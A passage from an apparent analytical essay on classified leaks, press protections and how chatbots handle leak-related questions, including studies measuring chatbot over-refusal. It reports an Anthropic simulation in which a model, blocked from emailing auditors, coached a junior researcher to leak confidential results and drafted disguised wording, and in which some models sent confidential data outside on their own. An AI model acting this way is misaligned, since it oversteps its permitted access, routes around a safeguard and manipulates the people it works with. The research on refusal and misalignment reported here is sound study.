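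Prosecutors asked to keep Brinksman in jail because of harm he might do in future. They argued that he had worked with covert officers and could reveal their names or sell what he remembered to a foreign adversary. His lawyer replied that this reasoning would justify jailing everyone charged with the offence. A magistrate judge pressed the government for facts and ordered his release, and a second judge upheld the order. Gosztola (2026), in *CIA Contractor Facing Espionage Act Charge Is Out On Bail*, reports that Brinksman is now in his mother's custody with location monitoring and may not contact Chávez. Brinksman has not been convicted of anything, and prosecutors have announced no charge against Chávez, though the release order calls her a "co-conspirator".

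### A reporter's other sources

A busy reporter holds the secrets of many people at once, which creates a risk that an anonymous dump does not. In January 2026, the FBI searched Natanson's home and took her phone, computers and other devices. This was the first time the Justice Department had searched a journalist's home in a national security leak investigation, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *In the matter of the search of the real property and premises* (2026). Natanson was not a target of the investigation and has not been charged. She had more than 1,000 sources in and around the federal government, and prosecutors conceded that only a small part of the seized material concerned Perez-Lugones.

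The courts have so far kept most of the seized material from the government. In February, Magistrate Judge William Porter, who had approved the search warrant, ruled that the court would search the devices itself. He refused to return them immediately because they might contain top secret material. He also criticised prosecutors for not telling him about the Privacy Protection Act, a 1980 law that limits searches for journalists' materials (CBS News, *Judge blocks DOJ from searching Washington Post reporter's phone and laptop*). In May, District Judge Anthony Trenga upheld the ruling, rejecting the government's argument that the Act did not protect these materials because the case involved national security (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Second judge maintains DOJ can't search data seized from Post reporter*, 2026).

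By then the seizure had done some damage, which did not depend on identifying Natanson's sources. She told the court that they had gone silent since the seizure, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In the Matter of the Search of the Real Property and Premises*.

An appeals court set a further limit in November, in a separate leak investigation. Prosecutors had obtained an order for LinkedIn to hand over records of several journalists' contacts over 18 months, during which the journalists had worked on nearly 1,000 stories. The records would have revealed every confidential source they had contacted there in that time. The three judges unanimously called the order "substantially overbroad" and told the lower court to narrow it. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press welcomed the ruling in *Federal appeals court blocks broad demand for journalist records in leak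 investigation* (2026). However, the judges refused LinkedIn's request to cancel the order entirely, as Boston 25 News' *Appeals court limits order for LinkedIn to disclose journalists' communications* explains. A narrower order could still identify the source the government is looking for, so the ruling protects the official mainly when someone else is under investigation.

### What the public learns

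Editors' choices also affect what the public finds out, and the careless route sometimes revealed more. In late August 2011, when WikiLeaks was releasing cables in bulk, the news agency McClatchy found one about a 2006 American raid in the Iraqi town of Ishaqi. It contained a UN investigator's allegation that soldiers had handcuffed and shot at least ten people, including young children. The Iraqi government said it would reopen its inquiry. The newspapers had had the cables for months without reporting this one, probably because no newsroom could read 250,000 documents closely.

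A careful outlet usually makes a disclosure easier to understand and harder to dismiss. Two former officials told CBS's *60 Minutes* in 2021 that Winner's document helped secure the 2018 elections. She had sent one short report about a specific threat, and *The Intercept* explained it. The report might have gone unnoticed in a dump of thousands, as the Ishaqi cable did for a time.

### How far the ranking holds

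In the comparison of cases below, "None public" means that officials have not publicly identified anyone who was injured, though they may have kept some harm secret.

| Disclosure | Who reviewed it first | Known harm to people in the files | Outcome for the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cables through newspapers, 2010 | Editors, with official comment | A politician faced a possible treason case | Manning served seven years |
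| Unredacted cables, 2011 | Nobody | A journalist fled; no confirmed deaths | The same sentence |
| Teixeira's chat groups | Nobody | None public; military damage disputed | 15 years |
| Winner's report | Editors, with official comment | None public | 63 months |
| Perez-Lugones (accused) | The *Post*'s reporters and editors | None public | Awaiting trial |
| Brinksman (accused) | Chávez; other checks unclear | None public | Released while the case continues |

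Careful outlets seem to protect people named in the files better, largely because they leave names out. They seem much less reliable at protecting the source. Teixeira's sentence was nearly three times as long as Winner's, but he disclosed far more than her one report and his material concerned a war in progress, so the difference is weak evidence that judges are more lenient toward leakers who choose a newspaper. Only the cables allow much of a comparison between routes, because the other secrets differed so much.

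The content of the official's file therefore matters as much as the route. Suppose that the part an editor would print does *a* units of harm and the part an editor would cut does a further *b*. A careful disclosure then does *a*, and a careless one does *a* + *b*, so the ratio *r* is 1 + *b*/*a*. Putting this into the earlier rule, *r* > 1 + *D*/*M*, gives

*b* > *a* × *D*/*M*.

*D* is still the number of extra people who stop under refusal, and *M* the number of extra people who take a careless route. With the first set of invented figures, *D*/*M* was 15/20, so refusal does more harm if what the editor would cut is more than three quarters as harmful as what the editor would print. With the less favourable figures, *D*/*M* was 15/3, so what the editor would cut has to be more than five times as harmful as what the editor would print.

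If the official holds a list of informants along with her evidence, *b* could be enormous, and it is easy to accept that a newspaper is much less dangerous than a dump. If she has only a two-page memo with no names or methods, an editor would have little to remove. Posting it online would then be about as harmful as giving it to a newspaper, and the displacement claim would give almost no reason to prefer guidance to refusal. Many real files are somewhere in between, and she can estimate where hers falls by asking what she would want cut if her own name were in it.

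## Who else is refused, and what reporting is lost

Many people who mention secret files to a chatbot have no plan to leak them. A refusal meant for a would-be leaker can also keep an employee from finding the inspector general, or a reporter from checking a document. Refusing a request that deserved an answer is called over-refusal, and the harm it does counts against refusal even if refusal works perfectly on leakers.

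### Messages that look like a leaker's

All of the following messages contain the word "classified", and none of them comes from a leaker:

| Who is asking | What they might write | Why they deserve an answer |
|---|---|---|
| An employee | "I think a classified programme at my agency is illegal. Who can I tell?" | The inspector general may lawfully hear the complaint |
| A reporter | "A source sent me a classified memo. How do I check that it's real?" | A mistake could mislead the public or hurt someone |
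| A lawyer | "My client gave classified files to a journalist. What defences are there?" | The client is entitled to a defence |
| A historian | "What did the classified cables on WikiLeaks show about Iraq?" | Newspapers have already reported on them |
| A novelist | "Why might my character decide to leak a classified file?" | The file does not exist |
| A former official | "Must my old agency clear a memoir about my classified work?" | She is trying to obey the rules |

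A rule that refuses any message containing "classified" would block all of these people but miss a leaker who writes "internal documents" instead. Honest users have no reason to avoid the word, so they would be the most likely to be refused.

Chatbots do sometimes react to words in this way. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in which people defended computer systems against attack. Models refused 12.2 percent of the requests overall. They refused 30.5 percent of those containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of equivalent requests without them. The gap persisted even when users explained that they were defending a system or had permission. These terms concern hacking, so the effect may be larger or smaller for words about secrecy.

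Models also refuse legitimate military questions. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31 public models refused between about 26 and 98 percent of 221 questions written by US Army veterans. The researchers' company makes military models, and the veterans chose questions they expected models to refuse. A question about how to file a complaint should be refused much less often than one about weapons.

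Refusal rates also vary widely between companies. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless biology research prompts in 91.7 percent of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 41.7 percent, though there were only 12 such prompts, each tried five times. On the full set of prompts, which also included riskier ones, Mistral Large 3 refused under 1 percent. An honest user's chance of getting an answer may therefore depend on which chatbot her employer provides.

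Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested newer models in August. The models refused only 0.4 to 2.8 percent of prompts in XSTest, a set of safe questions with alarming words, such as one about Harry Potter's criminal history. They refused 15.2 to 45.2 percent of prompts in FalseReject, which contains harmless requests that look more dangerous. Developers seem to have largely fixed refusals triggered by alarming words alone, but not the harder cases.

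About half of the refusals by one of the models, Claude Opus 5, came from a filter that screens messages before the model answers. A filter cannot ask the employee what she means or tell her about the inspector general.

When Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material as requests to explain the same topic, the models answered 263 of them. This suggests that a model that would refuse to help someone break secrecy law will usually still explain what the law forbids.

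### Refusing to help break indefensible rules

A chatbot can also be wrong to refuse someone who does want to break a rule, if the rule is bad enough. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 1,290 AI-written requests for help getting around a rule. For comparison, the rule was sound in 209 of them. In the rest, the rule was unjust or absurd, came from an authority with no right to impose it, was unfairly applied, or had an obvious exception. The authorities ranged from national governments to landlords.

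The researchers sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families. Another model judged the replies without being told which model had written them. When the rule was indefensible, the models failed to help 75.4 percent of the time. The figure was still 59.6 percent after excluding requests for knowledge that would be dangerous in other hands, such as how to defeat a security system.

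The models varied enormously:

| Model | Helped break an indefensible rule | Helped break a sound rule | Neither questioned the indefensible rule nor named a separate danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 58.0% | 33.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8% | 3.8% | 24.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.1% | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4, with extended reasoning | 9.7% | 0.0% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, without it | 7.7% | 0.5% | 27.8% |

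Grok-4 helped the most, but it also helped a third of the people who wanted to break a good rule. A developer that made its model refuse less might get the same result. The models often refused even when they recognised that a rule was questionable. More than half of the unhelpful replies discussed what was wrong with the rule, but human reviewers found that the judging model gave too much credit for this, so the true share is probably lower.

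Pattison and colleagues counted a reply as help only if the user could then break the rule. They counted everything else as refusal, including sympathy, alternatives and referral to a lawyer, so the 75.4 percent figure does not mean that three quarters of users got nothing useful. It includes a reply to a volunteer who left water in the desert for refugees and asked how to disable the tracker on his truck. GPT-5.4 mini declined, but offered to look into legal protections for aid workers and suggested groups with legal support.

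The engaged reply described earlier would also count as a refusal, because it withholds all operational help. Supporters of harm-reduction guidance therefore cannot use the headline figure to show that chatbots withhold guidance. The figures in the table's last column, which ranged from 0.5 to 33.7 percent across all 18 configurations, are closer to what they object to. Even some of the replies counted there may have included a useful referral. *Blind Refusal*, the researchers' article on the study in the Philosophy of Computing newsletter, notes that models often fell back on advice to confront the authority openly or use official channels, which is good advice for an official who has not yet tried the inspector general.

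Secrecy cases are also harder than the ones in the study. Pattison and colleagues kept a request only if a politically moderate person would see the injustice immediately and the message itself contained enough facts to establish it. The official's question would probably fail both tests, because reasonable people defend secrecy laws and her message doesn't show whether a court approved the programme. So a model might be right to refuse her, even if it is wrong to refuse help with an absurd parking rule.

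The study has no category for official secrets. Military command accounts for 47 of the 1,290 requests, 40 of them about indefensible rules, but the typical rules the researchers list for it concern uniforms, deployment and public criticism of commanders. Their definitions do include a leak as one example of a justified exception, in which a drug company employee reveals that the company hid bad trial results.

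The published request closest to a leak comes from a journalist in a country where criticising the president's economic policy is a crime. He wants to get a report on bribery past the national firewall. One model gave him usable advice and Qwen 3.5 Plus refused. His case is much easier to defend than that of an official who holds American secrets and could go to Congress.

### Newer models and people with something to report

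The models in *Blind Refusal* date from early 2026 or before, and developers have since released others. Newer models appear readier to answer legal questions. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models released between 2023 and 2026 on situations from 65 court cases in which someone without a law licence had given legal advice. In 58.4 percent of replies, the model went beyond general legal information and advised the user on their own situation. Such advice became more common over time, and referrals to lawyers became rarer.

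Escher and colleagues connect this to developers' choices. In its 2023 principles, Anthropic told its model to prefer replies that did not seem to give specific legal advice. It left that instruction out of its 2026 constitution. Claude Fable 5, released after the change, gave far more legal advice than the older Claude Haiku 4.5.

The cases covered matters such as immigration, bankruptcy and family law, not whistleblowing. If the trend extends to whistleblowing, an employee with a lawful report to make is now less likely to be refused, but also less likely to hear that she needs a lawyer. Four lawyers who reviewed some of the conversations found that chatbots failed to ask for essential facts and sometimes asked for sensitive details they did not need. An intelligence officer could commit an offence by answering such a question.

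In a simulation at Anthropic, a model went much further than giving advice. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional version of the company in which Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an office assistant called Atlas. The company was about to announce that a new model could resist a certain attack, but Atlas found an older test in which the model had failed against a much weaker version of that attack. Atlas took the problem to the evaluations lead, the team leader and finally the chief executive, who said he was confident in the result. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026), the executive was a simulated Dario Amodei, Anthropic's real chief executive.

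Atlas accepted the decision at first. Then the fictional company released the model, the evaluations lead resigned and the old test results disappeared. Atlas tried to e-mail outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. It turned to Jenny, a frightened junior researcher who had already been asking it questions. It gave her the evidence, listed ways to get the information out and kept her informed as outside researchers began to rely on the false result. It warned her she could lose her job and told her she did not have to act. When she asked for wording that would not look like whistleblowing, Atlas drafted it, and she posted the message where researchers from other companies could read it.

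This was the kind of operational help that critics of engagement fear. Jenny was undecided, and Atlas supplied both the evidence and much of the motivation. Lynch told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that "it's hard to claim that the person who leaked had all the agency here". The secrets belonged to a company rather than a government, but an assistant could use the same steps with the official.

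How often models would do this is unknown, because the researchers had no reliable automatic way to score coaching. They did count how often models sent confidential material outside on their own, which happened in nine of 260 runs, or about 3.5 percent. Each of the 13 models had 20 runs. Claude Opus 4.7 did it three times, six other models did it once each, and the remaining six never did.

Lynch and colleagues repeatedly revised the scenario to find failures. Atlas's instructions were to do the right thing "even when it's hard", and in the simulation it had been praised for helping staff raise earlier concerns. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told the Bureau that researchers can design such scenarios to produce a particular outcome. An ordinary chatbot also has no access to an employer's files, so it could not give the official any evidence she did not already have.

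### Could a refusal silence lawful reporting?

A chilling effect occurs when people hold back from lawful speech or reporting because they fear the consequences. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney looked for one among Wikipedia readers. He tracked views of 48 articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, before and after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in June 2013. Although the articles remained legal to read, monthly views fell from about 3 million to about 2.2 million within two months, and a rising trend turned into a falling one.

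The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, so some of the fall could have been a return to normal. The counts also left out Wikipedia's mobile site, which was growing in use. That might explain a slow decline but not a sudden one, and Penney found no similar drop in his comparison groups of articles. Marthews and Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2017) found a smaller fall in Google searches for terms that people thought could get them into trouble with the US government.

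Evidence from writers and journalists bears more directly on the loss of reporting. The writers' organisation PEN America surveyed 520 American writers in 2013, and 16 percent said they had avoided writing or speaking about a topic because of surveillance. Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union interviewed 46 journalists for *With Liberty to Monitor All* (2014), and many said officials had become less willing to discuss even unclassified matters. More recently, Hannah Natanson told a court that her sources went silent after the FBI seized her devices. All of this evidence is self-reported, and people who feel strongly about surveillance may be more willing to talk about it.

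A chatbot's refusal is a much weaker signal than a mass surveillance programme or an FBI search, because it threatens nobody and most users know that chatbots refuse harmless things. In Kireyev's logs, more than half of the refused users who sent another message repeated or rephrased the request.

Refusals could still discourage lawful reporting by misleading people about the law. Suppose the employee in the first table asks whom she can tell about an illegal programme, and the chatbot replies that it cannot help with disclosing classified information. She may conclude that every disclosure is forbidden, including one to the inspector general. Some people already believe something similar, like the AI worker who thought that going to a government channel would breach a confidentiality agreement. A refusal that confirms this mistake could stop her from reporting even if it doesn't frighten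 her.

The refusal might also frighten her. OpenAI automatically monitors conversations and may refer serious cases to the police, so if she knows this, she could take the refusal as a sign that the company has flagged her.

Several people have reached The Signals Network on ChatGPT's recommendation, so a good answer can also bring in reports that might otherwise never have been made. Neither those referrals nor the surveillance studies show how many lawful reports refusals prevent.

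### How the mix of users changes the balance

A developer can err by refusing someone with a lawful report or by engaging with an undecided leaker who then does harm. Which error does more damage depends partly on how many of each kind of person are asking.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people send similar messages about classified wrongdoing. Some are employees with lawful reports to make, and the rest are undecided leakers. Refusal leads 5 percent of the employees to give up on reporting, and each lost report allows two units of harm to continue. Engagement leads 2 percent of the undecided leakers to disclose secrets, and each disclosure does 20 units of harm. On average, refusing an employee results in 0.1 units of harm, and engaging with an undecided leaker results in 0.4.

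| Employees | Undecided leakers | Harm from refusing everyone | Harm from engaging with everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 50 | 95 | 20 |
| 800 | 200 | 80 | 80 |
| 500 | 500 | 50 | 200 |

The two policies are equally harmful when one person in five is an undecided leaker. In general, if refusing an employee costs *L* on average and engaging with an undecided leaker costs *H*, refusal is the better policy when the leakers' share of the messages is above

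*L* / (*L* + *H*).

The threshold depends heavily on the chilling effect. If a refusal leads only 1 percent of employees to give up, *L* falls to 0.02 and refusal is better once leakers make up about 5 percent of the total. Including novelists and historians lowers the average harm of a refusal further, because a novelist who gets no answer loses some time but no report is lost. But they also reduce leakers' share of the messages, so including them does not make refusal a better policy overall.

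The sum leaves out spies, who would gain little from guidance, and determined leakers. If the displacement claim is right, engaging with determined leakers would also prevent some harm by steering them away from careless routes, which would raise the threshold.

A developer can apply the 1,000-users exercise from Anthropic's constitution to each kind of request separately, instead of choosing one reply for every message that contains the word "classified". The difficult messages are those that ask which illegal route is less dangerous, because either a determined or an undecided leaker could have sent them.
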